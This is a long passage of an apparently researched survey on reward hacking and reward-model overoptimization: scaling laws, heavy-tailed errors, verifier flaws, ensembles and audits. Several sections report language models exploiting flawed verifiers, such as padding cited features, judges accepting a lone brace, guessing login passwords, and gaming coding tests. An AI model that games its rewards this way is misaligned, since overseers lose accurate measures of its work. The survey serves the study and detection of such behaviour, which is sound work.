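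In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI measured this rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90,000 of these to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, by best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and recorded the gold model's score.

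They measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence, which is the average log ratio between the new policy's probability for an answer and the original policy's. For best-of-n it depends only on n:

$$KL = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score's gain R followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha-\beta\ln d)$$

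Each combination of method and proxy has its own fitted constants α and β. Roughly, α sets the initial gain and β the later decline. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the reinforcement-learning curve at d = e^(α/β − 1). For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.25, best-of-n peaks at d = 2, or about 147 answers. The gain is 0.90 for 16 answers, 1.00 at the peak and 0.66 for 60,000 answers.

Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000 and then found that it predicted out-of-sample results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

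Reinforcement learning moved much further from the original policy than best-of-n did for a similar gain, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods. Adding a KL penalty worked like stopping training early and did not raise the gold score at a given divergence.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. They modelled the true rewards of possible answers as independent normal draws with standard deviation σ. If developers have M comparisons, and a fraction p of all possible answers is relevant to any given prompt, then the expected gain over the original policy satisfies

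$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{KL,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

The KL term limits the gain when the policy has barely moved, and the data term limits it when the comparisons cannot identify better answers. Once the two terms are equal, further optimization cannot raise the bound and risks exploiting the proxy's errors. Adding data also has diminishing returns. If the gain is proportional to √ln M, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about 40%.

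They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of up to 4 billion, and up to 8,192 answers per prompt. For the smallest proxy, √ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward and ln M explained 99.0%, too close to separate the two formulas. √ln M fit better for the larger proxies. For every proxy, the results clearly ruled out growth in proportion to M or √M.

The result still roughly held when a third of the labels disagreed with the gold model, because those disagreements were random. Neither this experiment nor the 2022 one includes systematic label errors, because both define the gold model's scores as correct.

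### When a single error can dominate

The worked case without the flaw relied on normally distributed errors, which are rarely extreme. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the outcome of extreme selection depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Errors are heavy-tailed if their probability falls more slowly with size than any exponential curve, which is usually thought to be true of stock-market losses.

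If scoring errors are independent of quality and have sufficiently light tails, and quality has no upper limit, the expected quality of answers above a score threshold grows without limit as the threshold rises. If the errors are heavy-tailed and quality is not, expected quality eventually returns to that of an average answer, because a very high score is then far more likely to come from one enormous error than from high quality combined with a moderate error.

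For example, suppose quality is normally distributed with variance 1, and the chance of an error above x is 1/x³. Answers that score above 10 then have an average quality of about 0.3, and answers that score above 100 have an average quality of about 0.03. If the errors were also normal with variance 1, answers that score above 10 would have an average quality of about 5.

The usual KL penalty also fails when reward errors are heavy-tailed. A policy can slightly increase how often it gives answers whose rewards are hugely overestimated, which raises its average reward without limit but barely changes its KL divergence. Capping the reward prevents this, but a flawed answer that reaches the cap still scores the same as the best answers. Kwa and colleagues add that a cap is unsuitable where extreme outcomes matter. For example, a share-trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive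 to keep a large loss from becoming ruinous.

One study tested two open reward models for heavy-tailed scores, using 30,000 random sequences and 16,000 written by a language model. The scores seemed mostly light-tailed. A search for high-scoring text found only small gains, on sequences that the language model would almost never write. This is some reassurance about those two models, but 16,000 samples would usually miss a flaw that occurs once in 100,000 answers.

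Even when errors have light tails, the winner's expected quality can stop growing as more answers are compared if the errors depend on quality. In one of the paper's examples, quality is standard normal, and only answers with a quality between −1 and 1 have any error, which is normal with mean 0 and variance 4. Nearly all the highest scores go to these middling answers, which limits the winner's expected quality. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but it is 1, because among middling answers, higher quality still makes a top score more likely.) Kwa and colleagues suspect that such dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall.

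### Limiting the effect of selection

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, studied regret, the difference in true reward between a good comparison policy and the method under test. Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error on ordinary answers. Let C measure how much more often the comparison policy gives its answers than the original model does. They proved that every method has cases in which its regret is at least

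$$\tfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}$$

Best-of-n can do much worse, because its regret can grow in proportion to √(nε²), ignoring logarithmic factors. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and the reward model overrates one answer in 1,000 by a full point. Its mean squared error, ε², is then only 0.001, but at n = 1,000, √(nε²) reaches 1, the full range of the reward.

InferenceTimePessimism, an alternative to best-of-n, weights each answer in proportion to how far its score exceeds a threshold and gives the rest no weight. It then accepts answers at random according to their weights. Because scores have a maximum, the method can raise an answer's original probability by at most a fixed factor. On a set of school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, while that of InferenceTimePessimism did not decline.

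Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reached a more favorable conclusion about best-of-n. They proved that, with a well-chosen n, it is close to optimal when judged by win rate, the share of comparisons in which its answer beats an ordinary one. The two results are compatible because win rate counts a disastrous answer as just one loss. That makes it a reasonable measure for creative writing but too lenient where one bad answer can do serious harm.

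As a simple remedy, they also propose drawing N answers and returning a random one from the top N/M. For large N, this makes any answer at most M times as likely as in a single draw. With M = 16, the flaw from the worked case reaches the user at most 1.6% of the time, even if N is 1,000 or 10,000. The chosen answer's expected quality is about 1.37, compared with 0.84 for the ordinary best of 1,000.

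But the developer still has to choose M. With M = 1,000, flawed answers would fill nearly the whole top group, and a developer can't tell that 1,000 is unsafe while 16 is safe without knowing how common the flaw is.

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved that the true reward under best-of-n changes direction at most once as n grows. They call this theorem the inevitability of reward hacking, although it also allows the true reward to keep rising. Their method, HedgeTune, uses some true scores to choose n by looking for the turning point.

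HedgeTune can also adjust soft best-of-n, which picks each answer with probability proportional to e^(λ × score), so the highest-scoring answer is the most likely choice but not a certain one. Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury (2026), in *Privacy Without Regret*, reach the same selection rule by adding random noise to the scores before taking the highest. The noise weakens the selection, which limits how much the chosen answer can benefit from the reward model's errors. In their experiments, accuracy collapsed at large n with best-of-n but not with the added noise.

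Soft selection still favours a flawed answer with an extreme score. If the worked case has 1,000 answers, λ = 1 and one flawed answer that scores 10, that answer has a weight of about 22,000 and the others have a combined weight of about 2,700, so the flawed answer is selected nearly 90% of the time. A smaller λ would make this less likely but would also give up some of the benefit of selecting good answers.

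All these remedies limit the damage from errors but don't correct them. A developer has to find the errors first, and checking random samples is an inefficient way to do that. In the worked case, experts who check 100 random answers have a 9.5% chance of seeing the flaw, but they are almost certain to see it if they check the highest-scoring answer from each of ten separate sets of 1,000.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea for training. In its method, experts label the kinds of answers that optimization against the current judge would favour, with extra weight on the rarer ones, and developers use the labels to correct the judge before the final training run. For a model with 100 bad answers that together make up 0.1% of its output, all overrated by the judge, the paper's formulas imply that about 1,500 labels chosen this way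 are enough to find all 100 with 95% probability. If developers instead used 70,000 labels on ordinary output, strong optimization would still very probably leave more than a tenth of the trained model's answers bad. The method also reduced reward hacking in tests on clinical notes and on flattery of users. Its guarantee assumes that the judge already agrees fairly closely with the experts, which a developer usually cannot verify.

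### When splitting the data does not help

One way to avoid an inflated score is to split the preference data in half, train a reward model on each half, choose the best output with the first model, and score it with the second. This removes errors that come from chance in the first half of the data, but not errors that both models share.

In the worked case without the flaw, suppose half of the error variance is specific to each reward model and half is common to both. The best of 1,000 outputs scores 4.58 on the model used to select it. Quality and the common error account for three quarters of the variance in those scores, and the other model shares both, so the same output scores 3.44 on it on average. The true value is still 2.29, so splitting the data has removed only half of the exaggeration. If both models overrate the same rare flaw, the second score does not protect against it.

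*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows how serious this problem can be in a common method of evaluating decision rules, such as rules for choosing which city to send each refugee to. The winner's curse means that the winning bidder in an auction tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value. Researchers using this evaluation method fit a model that predicts the result of each possible decision, choose the decisions with the best predictions, and then use a model to estimate the benefit. Of 55 papers in *Management Science* reporting such benefits, 53 relied on this method.

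Splitting the data makes the estimate reliable if the predictions are unbiased, but they are often biased, either because the model is too simple or because regularization pulls estimates toward an average where data are scarce. Suppose 10% of refugees with some rare background find work in one city and 30% find work elsewhere, while 40% of all refugees in that city find work. Two models trained on separate data may both predict 35% for the rare group there. An assignment based on the first model would send the group to that city, and the estimate from the second would support the choice, although the group's employment would fall from 30% to 10%.

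Bastani and colleagues then built a simulated version of the refugee problem in which no assignment could do better than chance. The standard method still estimated gains of about 60%, similar to the 22% to 75% in published studies. The estimates were also stable when the researchers resampled the data, so stability was not evidence that the gains were real.

Bastani and colleagues prefer to use actual outcomes. If an earlier program assigned refugees to ten cities at random, about a tenth of them went by chance to the city that a new rule would have chosen. Those refugees' employment rate is an unbiased estimate of how well the rule would have done, provided the researchers designed the rule on other data. The estimate is noisy because it discards nine tenths of the sample, but a larger sample reduces the noise. After Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism privately, one of the teams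 whose work they had examined re-estimated the gains from its refugee data without a predictive model.

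## Why more data from the same verifier does not reveal reward hacking

A trading strategy that did well in a backtest by luck usually does worse on new market data, because the luck doesn't repeat. Testing a model on new prompts exposes a lucky score in the same way. But if the model scored well because of a flaw in its verifier, the same verifier will still have that flaw when it grades the new answers, so the score can stay high.

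Suppose a strategy without skill had a Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over five years. Its expected ratio over the next five years is zero, and its chance of reaching 1.5 again is about 0.04%. Now suppose a coding model's programs pass their tests 90% of the time but work only 60% of the time, because all the tests omit the same kind of input. On new problems with tests of this kind, the pass rate will again be 90%, to within about one percentage point on 1,000 problems and a tenth of a point on 100,000. The extra data make the estimate of the pass rate more precise but do not reveal the 30-point gap between that rate and the share of programs that work.

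Simulator faults have the same effect in finance, which is why the planted strategy that had access to future prices also passed its holdout test. But a trading firm can eventually compare a backtest with real profit, which is its actual target, while a training run has only the verifier's score.

Verifier errors do less damage when they are random. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on verifiers, calls an error random if its probability depends only on whether the response is correct. It calls an error systematic if it depends on some property of the response, such as its format or a keyword. Suppose a verifier randomly accepts 10% of wrong responses and rejects 20% of correct ones. If a share *c* of a policy's responses is correct, its average reward is

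$$0.1 + (1 - 0.1 - 0.2)\,c = 0.1 + 0.7c$$

The reward still rises whenever correctness rises, although the signal is only 70% as strong. With a systematic error, the policy can raise its reward without becoming more correct, by producing whatever triggers the error. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) trained models using verifiers with systematic errors and found that learning slowed, stalled or collapsed, depending on the type of error. A verifier's overall error rate is therefore a poor predictor of how much it will harm training.

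### Training has no count of independent trials

Calculating the deflated Sharpe ratio requires the number of trials, and reinforcement learning has no simple equivalent of that number. A run with 1,000 updates and 4,000 responses per update scores four million responses, but they are not independent draws from one distribution, because each update makes responses similar to recent high-scoring ones more likely.

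For example, suppose a policy exploits a verifier flaw in one response out of 10,000, and each update raises the odds of doing so by 10%. The policy would exploit the flaw in about 1.2% of responses after 50 updates, 58% after 100, and 99.4% after 150. Independent draws from the original policy would still exploit it only 0.01% of the time.

This shift also makes earlier tests of a reward model less relevant. Liu and colleagues point out that an optimized policy may often produce outputs that were rare or absent in the preference data. A reward model can therefore predict held-out human comparisons well and still score the outputs of training wrongly.

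KL divergence cannot replace the count, because reinforcement learning and best-of-n reach similar gains at very different divergences. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found a similar relationship between proxy and true scores for both methods, so a developer might learn something about one method from the other, but only by using true scores, which the proxy cannot supply.

### When reward rises and correctness falls

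Moya and colleagues analyse this process by dividing a policy's outputs into correct responses, accepted errors and rejected responses. Let *p* be the probability that the verifier accepts a response, which is also the average reward, and let *q* be the share of accepted responses that are errors. The probability of a correct response is then *p*(1 − *q*). With dots for rates of change during training, it changes at the rate

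$$(1-q)\,\dot p - p\,\dot q$$

The first term is the gain from having more responses accepted, and the second is the loss from errors making up a larger share of accepted responses. Reward rises while correctness falls if the loss exceeds the gain at some point in training. Suppose the verifier accepts 60% of responses and 20% of those are errors. An update that raises the acceptance rate by one percentage point then lowers correctness if it also raises the share of errors among accepted responses above about 21.3%.

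Whether the error share grows depends on how the three kinds of output are connected inside the model. For each kind, let *s* be the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises the logarithm of its probability fastest. With G for correct responses, H for accepted errors and N for rejected responses, the error share grows if and only if

$$(s_H-s_G)\cdot(s_G-s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H-s_G\rVert^2 > 0$$

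Moya and colleagues call the second term hack bias. It is never negative, and it grows with *q* because accepted errors contribute to each update in proportion to how common they are. The first term, leakage, is positive when changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct responses. For instance, a neat layout might help correct answers pass and help wrong answers even more.

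In the simplest case, the model can give only one response of each kind, and each response has its own parameter. Leakage is −1 and hack bias is 2*q*, so the error share grows only if errors already make up more than half of accepted responses. In a real model, the responses share parameters, and this threshold can be anywhere.

In simulations with a simple policy, how correctness changed depended on what share of accepted responses were errors at the start. When the share was 10%, reward and correctness both rose. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the start.

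The team also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint with only those two digits correct. After 20 rounds of training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. Before these rounds, the researchers had taught the model to give correct responses as often as wrong ones that the verifier would accept. The experiment therefore shows that training can make a model rely almost entirely on a shortcut it already knows, but not how often models find shortcuts on their own.

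### Why the training record looks the same either way

Moya and colleagues prove that studying the record of training, even one that includes every prompt, response, reward and parameter update, cannot in general reveal which errors the verifier accepted.

The proof compares two possible worlds. In one, every response the verifier accepts is correct, and in the other, some are wrong. The verifier, prompts, starting model, training algorithm and random numbers are the same in both. The model therefore gives the same response to the first prompt, gets the same reward and is updated in the same way. The same is true of every later step, so the two training records are identical however long training continues. If the random numbers can differ, the records still have the same probability distribution.

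An alarm based only on the record must therefore go off equally often whether or not errors exist. If it has a 90% chance of detecting errors when they exist, it also has a 90% chance of a false alarm when they don't.

Knowing that some accepted responses are wrong doesn't reveal which ones. For every world in which the verifier accepts some wrong responses, there is another in which the correct responses and the accepted errors are swapped but the record is the same. A method that uses only the record to judge whether an accepted response is correct will be wrong at least half the time in one of these two worlds. Such a method also can't guarantee to make these errors rarer without making correct responses rarer, because an update that does so in one world makes correct responses rarer, but not the errors, in the other.

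A KL penalty has the same limitation, because it depends on the policy and not on which responses are correct. It does keep the probability of accepted errors within √(KL/2) of its starting value. That limit is 10 percentage points at a divergence of 0.02, but at a divergence of 2 it is 100 points, which allows any change. Choosing the best of about 20 answers is enough to reach a divergence of 2.

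### What the proof assumes

The impossibility results assume a verifier that stays the same, accepts every correct response, and provides the only information about correctness. (The growth condition also assumes idealized updates without sampling noise.)

Relaxing the second assumption, so that the verifier also rejects some correct responses, does not help the developer. There are then more possible worlds to tell apart, and they still include the indistinguishable pairs. Correctness also becomes harder to track, because correct responses that the verifier rejects can disappear during training without lowering the reward.

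Changing the verifier can help reveal reward hacking. If a developer adds valid tests and a response that passed the old tests fails the new ones, that response is incorrect. The new tests reveal the error by adding information that more data from the old verifier would not provide.

The third assumption is the least realistic. A programmer who sees that a solution just prints the expected outputs knows that it is wrong, even if the verifier accepts it. Moya and colleagues acknowledge that knowledge of the task can rule out one of the two worlds, in which case a monitor may succeed. The proof therefore shows only that a successful monitor needs some knowledge of correctness beyond the verifier's verdicts, which could come, for example, from audits of accepted responses.

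### Training with the true reward in view

Researchers cannot compute the true reward in most tasks, so they cannot watch a proxy diverge from it. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where the true reward can be computed. A set of rules allows or blocks an action according to ten features, such as the tool involved and the user's role, and a model must cite the features that caused each decision. There are only 124,416 possible combinations of feature values, so a program can work out exactly which features those are. The true reward is high when the model cites them and leaves out the others.

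The researchers trained a four-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against the exact reward and against seven kinds of flawed verifier. They also computed the true reward of every response, but did not use it for training in the runs with flawed verifiers. The model's true reward was 0.731 before training. The table shows its true reward after training, with two figures where they ran the training twice.

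| Verifier used in training | Its flaw | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency | Ignores unnecessary features if the cited ones settle the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | Rewards relevant features without penalizing irrelevant ones | 0.692 |
| Outcome only | Checks the decision but not the reasons | 0.714 |
| Noise, 5% | Misreads 5% of features at random | 0.821 |
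| Noise, 15% | Misreads 15% | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Noise, 30% | Misreads 30% | 0.641 |
| Outdated rules | Lacks one rule | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Coarse categories | Cannot tell similar features apart | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Language-model judge | Relies on a model to identify the cited features | 0.865 |

The sufficiency verifier's score ended at 0.940 in the first run, while true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The model had learned to pad its explanations. Late in training, one explanation cited eight features when only three determined the decision. The recall-only verifier had the same weakness, and its score ended at 0.974 while true reward was 0.692.

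The outcome-only verifier did harm in a different way. Nearly every response stated the right decision and scored 1. The training algorithm learns from differences between the scores of several responses to the same prompt, so it had nothing to learn from in 137 of the 150 steps.

The reliance on differences between scores also explains why some flaws did little harm. A verifier with outdated rules scored responses too low but still ranked them in nearly the right order. The language-model judge preferred the worse of two explanations only 9% of the time, and the model trained on it did as well as those trained on the exact reward. The researchers had expected the model to exploit this judge because it overrated responses at the start of training. The result is reassuring, but it comes from one judge in one run.

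Random noise did harm here, since the run with 30% noise ended with a lower true reward than the first sufficiency run. At that extreme level of noise, the verifier misreads at least one feature in about 97% of responses. It also gave low scores, ending at 0.456 in training, so a developer would have known that something was wrong, whereas the sufficiency run would have looked like a success.

The team repeated the experiment with different software and two models. Training on the sufficiency verifier gave a lower true reward than training on the exact one in all ten comparisons, by more than two standard errors in seven of them. The gap was between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original runs, and the researchers could not explain why it was smaller. The results are therefore much better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

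Before training, the researchers also measured how often each verifier preferred the worse of two explanations and whether it tended to score too high or too low. These measurements, together with a short pilot run that checked how often all the scores were tied, predicted which kind of failure would follow. But measuring a verifier's mistakes this way requires knowing the true reward for at least a sample of explanations.

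### What reward-model ensembles can correct

A learned reward model, unlike a fixed set of tests, has ordinary sampling error, because a different set of human comparisons would have produced a somewhat different model. Refitting the model on more comparisons reduces this error, with the diminishing returns that Aouad and colleagues measured, but scoring more answers with the existing model does not.

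Another remedy is an ensemble, a group of reward models that score the same response. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores. One takes the average. The other two are pessimistic:

$$R_{\text{worst}} = \min_i R_i, \qquad R_{\text{weighted}} = \bar R - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(R_i)$$

Suppose five reward models each give response A a score of 3, while four give response B a 2 and the fifth gives it a 9. B wins on the average score, 3.4 to 3, but A wins on the lowest score, 3 to 2. A also wins if we subtract the variance, weighted by λ = 0.5, from each average, which gives 3 for A and about −0.5 for B. These two pessimistic methods prevent one model's mistaken 9 from deciding the result. If all five models had wrongly given B a 9, B would have won under all three methods.

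Coste and colleagues used a larger reward model as the true reward and trained ensembles of five small ones on its preferences, a quarter of which they reversed. They chose the highest-scoring of up to 12,500 answers. As the number of answers grew, the true reward eventually fell with the plain average but never with either pessimistic score. Ensembles improved the final true reward by up to about 75% over single models. In reinforcement learning, pessimistic scores reduced the decline but needed a small KL penalty to prevent it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which removed much of the improvement.

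These conditions suit ensembles unusually well because, as in the earlier experiments with gold reward models, the labels contained no systematic errors that all five models could learn.

### Errors that ensemble members share

Results with real human preferences were less favorable. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained five versions of a language model from scratch with different random seeds and built five reward models from each. In one summarization test, they used these reward models to pick the best of many summaries, and a larger reward model judged whether the pick beat an ordinary summary. Summaries picked by single reward models won 85.3% of the time on average, compared with 87.3% for ensembles built from one version and 90% for ensembles drawn from all five.

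Even the most diverse ensembles did not prevent reward hacking. When the team trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of answers written as lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to roughly 50%. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality, but became shorter and lost numerical details when it was for factual accuracy. Every member of each ensemble rewarded these habits. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moves the policy far from the preference data, into regions where the reward models all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Their scores then agree, so a penalty for disagreement has no effect.

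Adding reward models to an ensemble helps only to the extent that their errors differ. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if the reward models are unbiased, a policy trained on *n* of them approaches the best achievable true reward at a rate of 1/√*n*, so using four times as many models roughly halves the remaining gap. If the models share a bias, a larger ensemble only brings the policy closer to the one that is best under the biased reward.

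Several teams have estimated how many independent judges a panel of language models is equivalent to. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and that adding judges beyond five had almost no benefit. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimated that ten judges were equivalent to 3.51, so even a unanimous verdict is much weaker evidence than it appears. Using different model families or prompt styles did not remove the shared errors.

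Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, used the Kish formula, which also gives the effective number of correlated backtests, and found that four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. That implies an average correlation of about 0.56 between their errors, and at that correlation even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 1.8. The estimate of 1.5 is probably too low, because they measured errors against another model's scores, and any mistake by that model looks like an error shared by all the judges.

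They also tested panels of one to five judges that chose among 32 answers to each school mathematics problem. Using five judges instead of one clearly reduced the exaggeration in the winner's score, but raised the share of correct choices by only 2.8 percentage points, to 10%. The model that wrote the answers was weak, so most problems had no correct answer to choose.

Afrin and Shihab prove that a panel's scores cannot reveal an error that all its judges share. If every judge overrates an answer by two points, their scores are the same as if the answer were two points better and they had rated it accurately.

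*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on the combined judgments of several evaluators. The reward was smoother than with one evaluator, and accuracy on school mathematics problems improved at first. But as training continued, accuracy fell while the combined reward kept rising, as had happened with a single evaluator.

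## Checking a trained model with a measure it was not trained on

A developer cannot tell from a verifier's own records which of its verdicts are wrong, so the developer needs an independent check, meaning a measure of the target that is not used in the reward and does not share the reward's known flaws. Developers can use such checks from before training begins until after the model's release.

### Auditing the verifier before training

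A language model acting as a judge may mark a mathematics answer as correct even when the answer is only an opening brace or the words "Thought process:". A developer can find such flaws by giving the judge worthless answers and counting how many it accepts. But a judge may have many flaws, and this count doesn't show which one a model trained with that judge will exploit.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested a way to predict it. Training can reinforce a pattern only if the model produces it and the judge accepts it. They therefore multiply the rate *p* at which the model produces the pattern before training by the judge's false-positive rate (FPR) for it. With N responses per training step, this gives the pattern's exposure, the number of rewards it should earn per step at the start:

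$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times FPR$$

The runs used 256 responses per step. A pattern that makes up 4% of responses and fools the judge 20% of the time has an exposure of 2.05. One that makes up 1% of responses and fools the judge 60% of the time has an exposure of 1.54, so the model should exploit it later, if at all.

The researchers trained a small model on mathematics problems, with the judge's verdict as the only reward, and used a hidden rule-based checker to record which answers were correct. They studied 14 known patterns. The model produced these by itself only 19 times in 174,760 responses, so the researchers added them to its earlier fine-tuning data in varying amounts. They counted a pattern as exploited once its share of wrong but accepted test answers had risen by at least five percentage points in two consecutive evaluations.

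This happened in 12 of the 36 main runs, which used seven judges. In all 12, the model first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only six of those 12 runs, and the model's highest production rate in only two.

A judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether the model would exploit it. One judge was 97.9% accurate, and the model exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. Its developers had fine-tuned it from a judge that was 93.3% accurate, which the model exploited in only one run. The fine-tuned judge accepted a lone brace as an answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original.

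Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the untrained model had solved once or twice in eight attempts. The training algorithm compares the eight responses to each problem with one another. If the judge accepts a share *q* of them, the weight of each accepted response in the update is

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

The judges accepted about 20% of responses on hard problems, which gives a weight of 1.87, and about 64% on easy ones, which gives 0.70. An accepted exploit therefore moves the model more than two and a half times as far on a hard problem as on an easy one. The hard and easy problems came from different mixes of sources, which may explain part of the difference. A developer should still include hard prompts in the audit.

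Fixing one flaw may not help for long. Lyu and colleagues repeated two runs, adding a rule that rejected the first pattern the model had exploited. The model exploited another pattern only 10 steps later in one run and 20 in the other. Exposure also doesn't predict what happens after the first exploit. In several runs, the model later switched to a pattern that the judge accepted more often.

The study covers one small model and known patterns that researchers had planted. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) search for unknown flaws by training a separate "hacker" model to score highly on a frozen copy of the reward model. In one comparison, they retrained the reward model on what the hacker found before using it to train Llama-3.1-8B on programming tasks. This clearly helped, although the share of programs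 that gamed the tests was still 32.3%, down from 56.9%. Success on held-out tests barely changed.

A search for reward hacks can also fail because the model doing it is too weak. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes an audit of the environments it uses to train models to operate a computer. About half of them rewarded hacking or made it possible. Some tasks opened on a login screen but gave the model no password, so training rewarded it for guessing common ones. Anthropic had tested these environments before training, but with older models that could not find certain hacks, and it had not retested old environments after improving its methods. It has since found that weaker models discover more of the hacks when given much more computing time and better prompts.

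### Comparing two scores during training

Once training starts, a developer can plot the reward alongside an independent score. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) applies this design to four coding models. A leaky evaluator supplies the reward, and a strict evaluator scores the same programs without affecting training. The models are probably improving if both pass rates rise, and probably exploiting the leaky evaluator if only its pass rate rises.

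Scoring the same programs with both evaluators gives a fairly precise estimate of the gap between their pass rates. If the strict evaluator accepts only programs that the leaky one also accepts, the gap is the share of programs that only the leaky one accepts. In that case, with one program for each of that study's 163 held-out tasks, a gap of 10 percentage points would have a standard error of about 2.3 points.

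Some of the gap may come from correct work that the strict evaluator rejects. Lyu and colleagues checked 200 of their hidden checker's verdicts by hand and disagreed with five, all of which rejected correct answers for being in the wrong format. They also measured exploitation as the increase from the start of training, so that errors the judge was already making did not count as hacking.

### How many outputs to audit

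Where no strict evaluator exists, people can examine a random sample of the outputs that the verifier accepted. If a share *r* of accepted outputs are errors, the chance that *n* audits include at least one is

$$1-(1-r)^n$$

If the error rate is 2%, 150 audits have a 95% chance of finding at least one error. The same formula gives about a 5% chance of finding no errors in 300 audits if the true rate is 1%, so a clean sample of 300 is good evidence that the rate is below about 1%. For a low error rate *r*, a 95% chance of finding at least one error requires roughly 3/*r* audits. The last column of the table assumes that an audit takes ten minutes.

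| Share of accepted outputs that are errors | Audits for a 95% chance of finding one | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 5 |
| 2% | 149 | 25 |
| 1% | 299 | 50 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 500 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 5,000 |

Measuring the error rate takes more audits than finding one error. Three errors in 150 audits give an estimate of 2%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 0.7% to 5.7%. *Truthgate* (2026) uses the same type of interval for the cheating rates of coding agents. The calculation assumes that auditors recognize every error. If they miss half, 300 audits that find no errors rule out only rates above about 2%.

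A clean sample describes the model only at that point in training. Suppose, as before, that a model exploits a flaw in one in 10,000 accepted responses, and each update raises the odds of the exploit by 10%. After 40 updates the rate is 0.45%, and 150 audits have about an even chance of finding an example. After 60 updates the rate is 3%, and the chance is 99%. The exploit doesn't reach half of responses until about update 97, so a team that audits 150 outputs every 20 updates would almost certainly find it in time to stop the run.

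Repeated checks on a strategy's profits raise the risk of a false alarm, because a worthless strategy can pass one of 20 checks by luck. Repeated audits don't raise the risk in the same way, because when an auditor correctly finds that a program doesn't work, the error is real no matter how many programs were audited before it.

### Using audit labels to correct training

Moya and colleagues designed a correction for cases where auditors label some of the accepted responses. Let *g* be the direction in which ordinary training moves the model's parameters, and *h* the direction that most quickly raises the probability of the audited errors. Moving against *h* makes those errors rarer, but it can make correct responses rarer too, because they depend on the same parameters. The correction therefore removes the part of *h* that lies along *g*:

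$$u = -\lambda\left(h-\frac{g\cdot h}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\,g\right)$$

Because *u* is perpendicular to *g*, a small step along *u* leaves the verifier's acceptance rate unchanged. In this analysis every accepted response is either correct or an error, so if the probability of accepted errors falls, the probability of correct responses rises by the same amount.

For example, suppose a model has two parameters, *g* is (1, 0), *h* is (0.6, 0.8), and the audits cover every error. Ordinary training raises the acceptance rate at a speed of 1, with errors contributing 0.6 and correct responses 0.4. The correction is −λ(0, 0.8), which reduces the growth of errors by 0.64λ and increases that of correct responses by the same amount. With λ = 1.5, errors fall at a speed of 0.36 and correct responses rise at 1.36. With λ below about 0.94, errors still grow, but more slowly than under ordinary training.

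The team tested this on the digit-replacement task, where 2.2% of responses were correct after ordinary training. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when auditors labelled every accepted response, and 95.2% when they labelled a random quarter of them.

The partial result is hard to apply in practice. Every prompt in the task offered the same shortcut, so auditing a quarter of the responses provided plenty of examples of it. In a run that scores four million responses and accepts half, auditing a quarter of the accepted ones would mean 500,000 audits. The guarantee also requires the audits to cover every error the model makes, although partial coverage can work if correcting the audited errors also reduces the others. Once audit labels influence training, the developer needs separate audits to measure the result.

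### Hidden tests and impossible tasks

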